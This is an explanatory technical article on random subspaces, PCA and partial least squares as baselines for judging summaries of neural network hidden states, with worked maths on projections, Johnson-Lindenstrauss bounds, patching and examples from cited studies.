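# PCA, partial least squares and random subspaces as baselines for summaries of neural network hidden states

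## What a summary of a hidden state claims, and what a baseline tests

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The *hidden state* is that list for one input, at one layer and one position (in a language model, a position is one word or piece of a word). It has d entries, where d might be 64 in a small network and several thousand in a large language model. Nobody can take in several thousand numbers at once, so researchers look for a smaller description that keeps whatever matters. In 1991, for example, Elman used principal component analysis to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word (described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

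Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. It takes very little computation, so if a more elaborate, trained description does no better, the training added very little. PCA is therefore a common *baseline*, a simple alternative that a proposed method ought to beat. Two other baselines are a random subspace, whose directions the researcher draws at random, and partial least squares (PLS), which picks directions for their covariance with some quantity of interest. Researchers often skip these comparisons. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults, and say that many claimed gains in interpretability come without an adequate comparison against, for instance, random activations or single neurons.

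### The vocabulary, in small numbers

A hidden state is a vector h with d entries, such as h = (3, 4, 0) when d = 3. A direction is a vector of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The *projection* of h onto u is the number uᵀh = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A *subspace* of dimension k is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding k independent directions. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane, and projecting h onto that plane keeps the 3 and the 4 and drops the third entry.

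*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. A projection that equals 1 on one input and 5 on another has mean 3 and variance 4. *Covariance* is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. If a target equals 10 on the first input and 20 on the second, the projection's deviations are −2 and 2, the target's are −5 and 5, and the covariance is 10. If the target were 15 on both inputs, the covariance would be zero, however much the projection varied.

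Projections get attention because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction and that a hidden state's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite a fair number of counterexamples.

The last term is R², the share of a target's variance that a prediction accounts for:

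$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here yᵢ is the true value for input i, ŷᵢ is the predicted value and ȳ is the mean of the true values. For targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the denominator is 10. Predictions whose squared errors add up to 2 score 0.8, and always guessing the mean, 3, scores 0. Predictions whose squared errors add up to 15 score −0.5, which is worse than ignoring the hidden state. *Held-out* R² is R² computed on inputs not used for fitting. This matters with hidden states because a linear regression with more activations than inputs can generally fit any target perfectly on the inputs it was fitted to, even pure noise.

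### What a summary might preserve

A *summary* maps the d numbers of the hidden state h to k numbers, with k smaller than d. A linear summary computes k projections, z = Uᵀh, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. Since z is a function of h, it can hold no more information than h does, and normally holds less. *Research agenda*, an essay on formalising abstractions of computations, points out that an abstraction can pass a test of consistency with the full computation and still be useless, because it can pass by keeping the entire state or by tracking only a constant. The essay therefore proposes that the abstraction must also be small and help to predict some stated aspect of the output. Likewise, a score for a summary of a hidden state means little until the researcher has fixed k and said what the k numbers are supposed to preserve.

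One candidate is the state itself. To test *reconstruction*, a researcher rebuilds h from the summary and measures the error. Barez and colleagues define the unexplained variance as

$$UV = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where ĥ is the rebuilt state and h̄ the mean state. This is 1 − R² with the hidden state in the role of the target. PCA has a special position here, since no other linear summary of the same size achieves a lower reconstruction error on the data that PCA was fitted to. A learned linear summary can at best tie with it there, so a researcher who wants to show that learning helped has to claim something else.

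The claim is usually about a *target*, such as the network's answer or a named variable like the sentiment of a sentence. To test *prediction*, the researcher trains a readout to predict the target from the k numbers and scores it on held-out inputs. A readout from a network's activations is called a probe. A good score shows that the target can be decoded, but not that the network uses that information, because a layer can carry information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

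The most demanding claim is that the summary captures the state's *effect on the output*, and testing it requires interfering with the network while it runs. Let P = UUᵀ, so that Ph is the part of the state inside the subspace. In *ablation* the researcher removes that part, replacing h with h − Ph (or putting the average value there instead of zero), and watches what happens to the output. In *patching* the researcher runs the network on a source input, stores Ph from that run, then runs it on a second, base input and swaps the stored part in:

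$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} - P h_{\text{base}} + P h_{\text{source}}$$

Suppose a score for the network's answer is 1 on the base input and 5 on the source input. If patching the subspace raises the base input's score to 4, it has carried over (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 of the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio can be above 1 or below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the two inputs have nearly equal scores without patching.

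Patching tests whether the contents of the subspace are enough to shift the output, and ablation tests whether the output suffers without them. A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because redundant pathways can compensate for the removed part, leaving the behaviour unchanged even though the part contributed to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this "hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023, in its discussion of false discoveries in the field.

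A study can easily measure one of these things and report another. *The Dead Salmons* lists this among its four basic failure modes, and its example is decodability offered as proof of computation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence on how much the choice matters in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten systems whose correct high-level explanations they knew, added deliberately broken versions of those explanations, and checked whether more than thirty metrics could tell the sound ones from the broken ones. Only metrics based on intervention did so reliably, and only when the test also intervened on the variables that the explanation left out. The systems were simulated and the explanations hand-built, so the result applies to subspaces only by analogy. The equivalent test would disturb the d − k directions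 that a summary discards as well as the k that it keeps.

### Why a high score says little by itself

Suppose a summary with k = 16 predicts its target with a held-out R² of 0.9. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether such a figure is high or low. There are at least three ways to get 0.9 without finding anything special.

The hidden state may be redundant, so that almost any 16 numbers from it would do. Text embeddings, the vectors that some models produce to represent a whole passage, can be very redundant. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two embedding models lost very little classification performance when their vectors were cut to 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original. Redundancy varies a lot between models, since an older one, E5-large, lost about 13 points at 128 dimensions. It also varies between tasks, and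 retrieval suffered more than classification. The dimensions don't seem to need careful selection. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that Takeshita and colleagues removed up to half of them at random and saw only minor losses in retrieval and classification. These results are for finished embeddings, not intermediate states, so the percentages may not transfer.

The target may be easy to predict, even from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons* includes a small demonstration with the language model BERT in which all the weights were random. A simple probe, trained to predict sentiment from activations averaged over each of 300 film-review sentences, reached nontrivial accuracy in cross-validation, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about the input words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports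 a similar problem in part-of-speech tagging, where probes on the second layer of the language model ELMo scored about as well as probes on a random representation.

A probe's high accuracy may also come from the probe itself rather than the hidden state. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. As a control, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random label and measured how well the probe learned those labels, which it could do only by memorising them. They called the gap between real and control accuracy *selectivity*, and found it high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones. Interventions have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a flexible enough mapping can align even a randomly initialised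 network with any causal model the researcher chooses.

To compare a summary with a baseline, the researcher replaces the learned directions with ones that take little compute to find, and keeps k, the inputs, the target and the readout the same. Redundancy, an easy target and a strong readout will raise both scores, so any remaining gap has to come from the choice of directions.

### What each baseline uses

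The three baselines differ in how much information goes into choosing their directions.

| Baseline | Uses the states? | Uses the target? | Question behind the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | No | No | Did choosing directions help? |
| PCA | Yes | No | Did anything beyond variance help? |
| PLS | Yes | Yes | Did anything beyond linear covariance help? |

Random subspaces and PCA are *target-blind*, so a researcher could compute both before deciding what to predict. PLS uses the target, and its first direction is the one whose projections have the largest covariance with it. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, put PLS in the same family as linear probes. The table ranks the baselines by their inputs, but their scores need not follow the same order. All k PCA directions can capture large variation unrelated to the target,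 in which case a random subspace, which captures a little of all the variation, may beat PCA.

A random subspace is sometimes called a "no-information baseline", which is misleading because its k coordinates are still measurements of the hidden state, even though no information goes into the choice of directions. Suppose every state lies on one line, h = h₀ + tv, where h₀ and v are fixed and only the number t varies with the input. Projecting onto a random direction u gives uᵀh₀ + t(uᵀv). A linear readout can recover t, and therefore the whole state, exactly from this value unless u is perpendicular to v, which has probability zero. Real hidden states don't lie on a single line, but the more redundant they are, the closer they come to this case.

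So a random subspace can score well above zero, and a summary that only matches it may still carry information about the target. A null test has to break the link between state and target. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki do this with a permutation test, which shuffles the target values among the inputs, refits, and repeats. Randomising the network's weights, as in the BERT demonstration, tests whether the network's training mattered, while using a random subspace of the trained network tests whether the selection of directions mattered.

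Control tasks have a similar problem. Their random labels were supposed to isolate what the probe could learn without help from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the original, so the original model's representation had been helping the probe with the random labels.

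PLS is even further from a null baseline. It is a simple supervised method that should score fairly well on held-out data when the target is predictable. If a learned summary loses to PLS, a standard method with the same training targets has found better directions, or the same ones with less computation. Beating PLS is informative only if the learned summary had no more data. PLS can also have an advantage over the summary. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active entries of a large dictionary, never uses the target in training, so PCA is a fairer baseline for it. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, trains a subspace on the results of patching, a signal that none of the three baselines use.

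One experiment shows why a single baseline is rarely enough. In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026), the experimenters took a recurrent network with a 64-dimensional hidden state and looked for a plane (k = 2) in which the state just before a cue was related to the strength of the network's response. They learned their plane from activity without any input, so it was target-blind, and rescaled the coordinates in every plane to unit variance so that planes with larger swings had no advantage. The response gradient across the learned plane was 0.268, higher than in all 1,000 random planes they drew. But PCA reached 0.254, and jPCA, a relative of PCA that looks for rotations, reached 0.255. Choosing the directions clearly helped, but choosing them by variance, as PCA does, gave nearly all of the benefit. The experimenters' explanation is that a network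 trained on a simple task is itself low-dimensional, so different methods may converge on the same plane.

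## Random subspaces: what an unchosen projection keeps

A random subspace is chosen without using the hidden states, but it can still be hard to outperform. The difficulty depends mostly on how many directions the states vary in, as some short algebra shows.

### Drawing a random subspace

To draw k directions in a d-dimensional state space:

1. Fill a d × k matrix G with independent draws from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1.
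2. Orthonormalise the columns, meaning turn them into perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The usual tool is the QR decomposition, which factors G into UR, where U holds the perpendicular unit vectors and R is a k × k triangular matrix.
3. Replace each hidden state h with the k numbers z = Uᵀh, and score z exactly as you would score the learned summary.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, and report the spread of the scores as well as their average.

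Step 1 uses the normal distribution because a vector of independent normal entries is equally likely to point in any direction. A vector with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would point towards the corners of a cube too often. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) describes an equivalent procedure that draws the first direction uniformly from the unit sphere and each later one uniformly from the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

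For d = 4096 and k = 64, the decomposition takes a fraction of a second. Scoring takes most of the time, particularly with patching, because each new subspace requires running the network again.

### How much of a vector survives

On average, a random subspace keeps k/d of any vector's squared length. To see this, take the matrix P = UUᵀ, which projects onto the subspace. For the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) it is

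$$P = uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 & 0 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries add up to 1, the squared length of u. With k perpendicular unit vectors they add up to k. Now average P over all possible draws. The direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) is just as likely as u, and its matrix has −0.48 where this one has 0.48, so the off-diagonal entries average out to zero. No axis is special, so the d diagonal entries all have the same average, and since they add up to k, that average is k/d:

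$$\mathbb{E}[P] = \frac{k}{d}\,I, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|Ph\|^2 = h^\top\,\mathbb{E}[P]\,h = \frac{k}{d}\,\|h\|^2$$

With d = 4096 and k = 64 the fraction is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Individual draws vary around it. For one fixed vector, the standard deviation of the fraction, relative to its mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-k)}{k(d+2)}} \approx 0.18$$

so roughly two draws in three keep between 1.3% and 1.8%. When k is much smaller than d, this spread is close to √(2/k). It is therefore about 100% for a random plane, which is a good reason not to rely on a single draw when k is small.

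A random subspace also captures k/d of the states' total variance on average, whatever their covariance. But the share of variance a subspace captures is a poor guide to its relation to a target. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, whose network experiment the previous section described, also covers recordings from 44 regions of the mouse cortex. A random plane should keep 2/44, or 4.5%, of their variance on average. The two leading principal components kept 87% of the variance at rest and the learned plane only 0.6%. Yet the gradient in the animals' response probability was 0.151 across the learned plane and 0.050 across the PCA plane, after the experimenters rescaled every coordinate to unit variance. The learned plane's gradient was also near the top of the distribution from 2,000 random planes.

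### Distances between states

Although a random projection shortens every vector, it shortens most of them by about the same factor, so the states keep roughly the same arrangement. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved a precise version of this in 1984, and Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, gave a short proof with explicit constants. Take any n points in d dimensions and an error ε between 0 and 1. If

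$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

then there is a linear map f into k dimensions that satisfies, for every pair of points u and v,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|u-v\|^2 \le \|f(u)-f(v)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|u-v\|^2$$

The map f projects onto a random subspace and then multiplies by √(d/k) to undo the average shrinkage. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.5, the numerator is 4 × 6.908 = 27.63 and the denominator is 0.125 − 0.0417 = 0.0833, so k must be at least 332. Every distance between states then stays between 0.71 and 1.22 times its original value (the square roots of 0.5 and 1.5). The bound does not depend on the original dimension d. With the same ε, a million states would need only 664 dimensions.

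The proof starts with one pair of points. By symmetry, projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random vector of the same length onto the first k axes, and the projected length is rarely far from its average. With k as above, the chance that a given pair ends up outside the limits is at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them does is at most 1 − 1/n. Each draw therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/n, which is 0.1% for 1,000 states. This proves that a suitable map exists, and Dasgupta and Gupta suggest repeating the draw until one works. For a high success probability from a single draw, Achlioptas's *Database-friendly Random Projections* gives a version for random matrices without orthonormalisation. Replacing the 4 in the bound with 4 + 2β makes the success probability at least 1 − n^(−β).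 For β = 1 and 1,000 states, 498 dimensions give at least 99.9%.

These figures are conservative because they cover the worst of 499,500 pairs. For one fixed pair, k = 64 already gives the squared distance a relative standard deviation of 18%, so a 50% error is almost three standard deviations. High precision takes many more dimensions, and at ε = 0.1 the bound for 1,000 states is 5,921, more than the 4,096 in the original state. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) lowers the required k somewhat, but in general k can't be lowered much further. Dasgupta and Gupta cite a result by Alon that n points at nearly equal distances from each other need almost as many dimensions as the lemma gives.

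A random projection roughly preserves distances and angles, so it tends to keep classes separate if they lie far apart. Suppose all states have length one, and that for some unit vector w the score wᵀh is at least 0.5 on one class and at most −0.5 on the other. After w and h are both projected and rescaled, a readout can compute the same score with some random error. At k = 64 the error's standard deviation is about 0.14 for states right at the margin, so few states end up on the wrong side of zero. If the margin were 0.05, the error would usually be larger than the margin. A random subspace is therefore likely to do well on coarse distinctions between inputs, so a learned summary has more room to show an advantage on fine ones.

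### Two extremes for a linear readout

The lemma makes no assumption about how the states vary, but this variation matters a lot for a linear readout that predicts a numerical target, as two extreme cases show.

In the first case the states are isotropic, which means they vary equally in all d directions without any correlation between them. Let w be the weights of the best linear readout from the full state. The directions that the projection drops are uncorrelated with those it keeps, so nothing in z can stand in for them, and

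$$R^2_{z} = \frac{\|U^\top w\|^2}{\|w\|^2}\; R^2_{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[R^2_{z}] = \frac{k}{d}\; R^2_{\text{full}}$$

If the full state predicts the target with an R² of 0.9, a random 64 of 4,096 dimensions can be expected to reach 0.014.

In the second case the states all lie in a subspace of r dimensions, with r no larger than k. The projection maps two different states to the same point only if their difference is perpendicular to all k random directions. Within the r-dimensional subspace, the vectors perpendicular to the first random direction form a subspace of r − 1 dimensions. Each further direction removes one more dimension, unless it is exactly perpendicular to everything remaining, which has probability zero. After r directions only the zero vector is left. The projection is therefore one-to-one on the states, so a linear readout can undo it and the R² is the same as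 for the full state. With r = 20 and k = 64, the random subspace reaches an R² of 0.9 instead of 0.014, although in both cases it keeps about 1.6% of the squared length. The line of states in the previous section is the case r = 1.

### Noise and limited data

Real states never lie exactly in r dimensions, and even a little variation in the other directions can matter, because the projection mixes it with the part that carries the target. Suppose one direction has λ times the variance of each of the others, and the target is the projection onto that direction. If the random subspace keeps a fraction s = k/d of that direction's squared length, the best linear readout from z achieves

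$$R^2 = \frac{\lambda s}{\lambda s + 1 - s}$$

The readout from the full state would achieve 1. For d = 4096 and k = 64, the random subspace does as follows:

| Variance of the target's direction, relative to each other direction (λ) | Its share of the total variance | R² from 64 random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.14 |
| 63 | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.94 |

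The first row is the isotropic case, and as λ grows the states approach a line. A direction with only 1.5% of the total variance gives an R² of 0.5, so a random subspace can predict quite well even when no direction dominates. It predicts a target in a low-variance direction less well, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about d/k, which is 64 here.

When the target involves several directions, the projection also preserves some of them less well than others. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) credits Sarlós with making explicit that the distance guarantee extends from n chosen points to all vectors in a low-dimensional subspace at once. For an r-dimensional subspace, this requires k to be well above r. With r = 20 and k = 64, the worst-preserved direction in the subspace keeps roughly 0.3% of its squared length, compared with an average of 1.6%. With r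 = k, it keeps almost nothing. The projection is still one-to-one on the subspace, but a readout needs a huge weight to recover that direction, which also amplifies any noise.

Limited data reduces accuracy further because the readout's weights are estimates. Suppose 64 random coordinates would give an R² of 0.9 with unlimited data. If a researcher fits ordinary least squares, the expected held-out R² is about 0.89 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.72 with 100 (assuming normally distributed coordinates). A learned summary with 64 coordinates loses the same accuracy if the researcher fits its readout in the same way. But a summary that concentrates the target in one or two coordinates can use a smaller readout, which needs far less data.

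A small sample can also make states look more redundant than they are. Because n points never span more than n dimensions (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026), 50 hidden states always satisfy the low-rank condition for k = 64, even if the network's states vary in thousands of directions. The projection loses nothing about those 50 states, but new states will have components outside their span, and the readout will do badly on them. This is another reason to score the baseline on held-out inputs.

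### Interventions have no readout

Redundancy helps a random subspace much less in patching than in prediction. Let δ be the difference between the source state and the base state. Patching adds Pδ to the base state, and the average of Pδ over draws is (k/d)δ. If the output responds roughly linearly, a random subspace carries over k/d of the difference on average. With 64 of 4,096 dimensions this is 1.6%, whether the states vary in 20 directions or in all of them. In prediction, a readout can scale the shrunken coordinates back up, but in patching the rest of the network receives them as they are. Patching can't correct this by multiplying by √(d/k), as the Johnson-Lindenstrauss map does, because it needs a strict projection to swap the contents of the subspace and leave everything else alone. The *Lecture Notes* point out that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss map is typically not a strict projection.

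The same random subspace can thus be a strong baseline for prediction and a weak one for patching. For patching, the ratio k/d matters a great deal. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares subspaces shared across a model's layers with random ones of equal dimension. In Llama-3.1 70B, the shared subspace had about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, or 14%, and clearly beat the random ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, it had about 1,537 of 2,048, or 75%, and the random subspaces often matched or exceeded it. A random subspace with 75% of the dimensions should carry over about three quarters of the difference, which leaves little room for any other subspace to do better. Xu and colleagues take the result as a sign that smaller models use more diffuse representations, which may also be true.

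Ablation has a similar problem. Removing a random subspace leaves h − Ph, which on average is (1 − k/d)h. When k is much smaller than d, this is a slightly shorter copy of the original state, so the removal should rarely do much damage. Xu and colleagues found that ablating random subspaces of Llama-3.1 70B had only small effects even at 2,048 dimensions, a quarter of the state.

### When the comparison is informative

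If a learned summary beats nearly all random subspaces of the same dimension, the choice of directions mattered. Choosing them by variance might still have worked nearly as well, as it did in the recurrent network of the previous section.

The baseline is too strong when random subspaces already score close to the full state, because no summary can then beat them by much. A tie in that case reflects the redundancy of the states and doesn't count against the learned directions. This happens in prediction when k exceeds the number of directions that carry appreciable variance, and in patching when k is a large fraction of d. The baseline is too weak when k/d is tiny and the score depends on how much of the state the subspace contains. Almost any directions chosen by looking at the states will then beat it, so even a large margin is weak evidence for the learned directions.

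Varying k helps with both problems. Suppose a learned summary reaches an R² of 0.85 with two dimensions, and random subspaces need 60 to get there. That difference is much more informative than a tie at k = 64, where both would score about 0.9. A researcher can also match subspaces by the variance they capture instead of by their number of dimensions, which removes part of the advantage of high-variance directions.

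### Other ways of drawing at random

Some researchers skip the orthonormalisation and project with G itself. Independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular (for d = 4096, the cosine between two of them is typically around 0.016), and Achlioptas remarks that surprisingly little is lost by doing this. The choice makes no difference to an ordinary linear regression, because G and U span the same subspace. It matters in patching and ablation, because GGᵀ is not a projection even after rescaling.

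*Sparse random projections* replace most of the normal entries with zeros. In Achlioptas's version, an entry is zero with probability 2/3, and otherwise +√3 or −√3 with equal probability. Each coordinate of z then uses only a third of the activations, and the bound on k is no worse. Entries of +1 and −1 with equal probability work too. *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2024) identifies a general property behind such results. The entries are sub-Gaussian, meaning that very large values are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution. The savings matter for large databases, but applying a dense 4096 × 64 matrix to hidden states takes little compute, so there is seldom a reason to prefer a sparse one.

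Another method is to pick k *random neurons*, that is, k of the d activations. The average projection matrix is again k/d times the identity, so the average share of squared length kept is the same, but the spread around that average can be very different. If a vector has all its length in one activation, 64 random neurons out of 4,096 keep all of it with probability 1/64 and otherwise none. If its length is spread evenly over all the activations, they keep exactly 1/64 of its squared length every time. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss guarantee therefore does not hold, since two states that differ in a single activation usually become identical. Random neurons are a sensible baseline for a summary that consists of selected neurons. For a summary made of general directions, a poor score for random neurons could simply mean that a few activations hold most of what matters.

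The remaining variant draws random directions inside the span of the m leading principal components. If V is the d × m matrix whose columns are those components, and Q is a random m × k matrix with perpendicular unit columns, drawn as before, then the columns of U = VQ span the subspace. On average, this subspace captures k/m of the variance in the span. If 100 components hold 90% of the total variance, 64 random directions among them capture 0.64 × 90%, or about 58%, compared with 1.6% for directions drawn from the whole space. This baseline is still target-blind, but it uses the states. It is much harder to beat in patching and ablation because it moves or removes a substantial part of the variation. If a learned summary beats ordinary random subspaces but only ties with these, its advantage probably comes from using directions in which the states vary.

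## Principal components: what variance reveals and what it misses

A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state space captures about 1.6% of the states' variance on average. PCA picks the 64 directions that capture the most variance, sometimes nearly all of it. No other 64-dimensional linear summary reconstructs the states better. But PCA can miss a target completely, because a network can depend heavily on directions in which its states hardly vary.

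### The procedure

1. Compute the mean state h̄ over the sample and subtract it from every state.
2. Form the d × d covariance matrix C, whose entry (i, j) is the average product of centred activations i and j.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the unit vectors v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the states along v. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keep the top k as the columns of a matrix V.
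4. Replace each state with the k numbers z = Vᵀ(h − h̄). To rebuild the state, compute ĥ = h̄ + Vz.

The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain this in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on the use of PCA in neuroscience.

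Take four states with d = 2, namely (13, 5), (7, −1), (11, 1) and (9, 3). Their mean is (10, 2), so the centred states are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 9 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1, so the first component holds 90% of the variance. With k = 1, the state (13, 5) becomes the number 6/√2 ≈ 4.24, and you can rebuild the state exactly from it. The state (11, 1) becomes 0, so the rebuilt state is the mean, with a squared error of 2. The average squared error over the four states is 1, which is the eigenvalue of the dropped component.

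Without centring (step 1), the matrix in step 2 is C + h̄h̄ᵀ, and the first direction mostly follows the mean. In the example, this direction lies 13° from the first axis, close to the mean state at 11°, while the true first component lies at 45°. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) skips centring on purpose when it tracks a network's weights during training, because the quantity of interest is their displacement from the starting point.

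### Why no linear summary reconstructs better

Let P be the projection onto any k-dimensional subspace. By Pythagoras, the total variance is the part that P keeps plus the average squared reconstruction error, so keeping the most variance and making the smallest error are the same goal. The variance kept is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j w_j, \qquad w_j = \|P v_j\|^2$$

Each weight wⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k. The sum is therefore largest when the k largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, and the PCA subspace gives these weights.

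Using directions that aren't perpendicular, or a separate linear map to rebuild the state, doesn't make a summary more accurate than PCA on the fitting data. The rebuilt states still lie in a flat k-dimensional set, and projection already finds the nearest point in such a set. Even a nonlinear encoder doesn't help if a linear map rebuilds the state from its k numbers. To beat PCA on the fitting data, a summary needs a nonlinear decoder or different directions for different inputs, as in a sparse autoencoder. On held-out states, a learned linear summary could do slightly better because PCA uses an estimated covariance, but the difference should be tiny with plenty of data.

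### Effective dimension

The eigenvalues also indicate how many directions the states really use. One measure is the *effective dimension*, also called the participation ratio:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this is r. Eigenvalues of 5 and 5 give 100/50 = 2, and the example's eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give 100/82 ≈ 1.2.

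Some researchers instead count the components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) does this with thresholds such as 98%, and *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes the same kind of cutoff. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose d = 501, with one eigenvalue of 50 and 500 eigenvalues of 0.1 each. The effective dimension is 4.0, but it takes 401 components to reach 90% of the variance. For a target that lies along one of the small directions, 64 random dimensions would give an R² of only about 0.13, even though 64 is far above the effective dimension. It's safer to look at the whole list of eigenvalues than to rely on either measure alone.

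The effective dimension also does not show whether a network has learned anything. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes a network whose recurrent weights start out very small. PCA finds roughly one dimension both before and after training, but the activity is concentrated along the input direction before training and along a learned direction afterward.

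### Variance is not use

Suppose a network computes its output as 0.1a + 10b, where a and b are uncorrelated directions of the hidden state with variances 100 and 1. PCA with k = 1 keeps a and captures 99% of the hidden state's variance. But a contributes only 0.1² × 100 = 1 to the variance of the output, while b contributes 10² × 1 = 100, so a readout from the first component predicts the output with an R² of about 0.01.

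Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) produced this situation in trained recurrent networks, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*. In their main example a network receives a brief pulse and must then generate a clockwise or an anticlockwise rotation across two outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the activations, z = wᵀx, which one can write as

$$z = \rho\,\|w\|\,\|x\|$$

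where ρ is the correlation between the output weights w and the state x. The task fixes the size of z, and noise during training prevents ‖x‖ from becoming small. If the output weights start small, ρ has to be large, and the output comes from the leading components. Schuessler and colleagues call this *aligned*. If the weights start large, ρ has to be small, and the output comes from directions with little variance, which they call *oblique*.

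PCA gives similar results for the two kinds of network, with 90% of the variance in 4 components for the aligned example and 5 for the oblique one. But when Schuessler and colleagues fitted the output from the two leading components, the R² was 0.99 for the aligned network and 0.005 for the oblique one, which needed eight components to get above 0.9. In the oblique network's two leading components, activity rotated the same way in both conditions, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions. The difference between small and large output weights held across five neuroscience tasks, and Schuessler and colleagues note that the default initialisation in standard software has large output weights.

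The oblique network uses its leading components to produce the output over time, even though you can't read the output from them at any one moment. When the experimenters briefly pushed the state along the output weights, the output jumped but then recovered. A push along the leading components had a more lasting effect, because those components carry the activity that keeps the network's rhythm going. A researcher could therefore draw opposite conclusions about PCA from a prediction test and an intervention test of the same network.

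Recordings from monkeys fall between the extremes. Schuessler and colleagues divided the number of components needed to fit the animal's movement (R² above 0.9) by the number holding 90% of the variance. The ratio was 0.7 to 0.8 for a cycling task and 0.4 to 0.5 for two tasks with hand or finger movements. It was as low as 0.03 to 0.06 in the two largest brain-computer interface datasets, where monkeys moved a cursor directly with their recorded neural activity. The readout in such experiments is typically set to lie within the leading components, so PCA should do well there. Only the cycling data were averaged over trials, so the comparison between tasks is rough.

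### A case where the leading components do well

Image classifiers look much better for PCA. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, took a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with eight processing blocks, which classified the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 92.5% accuracy. They projected the activations after each block onto the leading components and trained three simple classifiers on the result:

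- *k-nearest neighbours*, which takes a vote among the ten closest training images
- *nearest class centre*, which picks the class whose average state is closest
- a linear *support vector machine* (SVM), which learns its own weights for the components

From the fifth block onwards, all three reached the network's own accuracy within about ten components. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of that accuracy. Harley and colleagues favour a plausible explanation, *neural collapse*, in which all states of a class cluster around their class average. Ten class averages differ in at most nine directions, so if most of the systematic variation is between classes, PCA captures it with few components.

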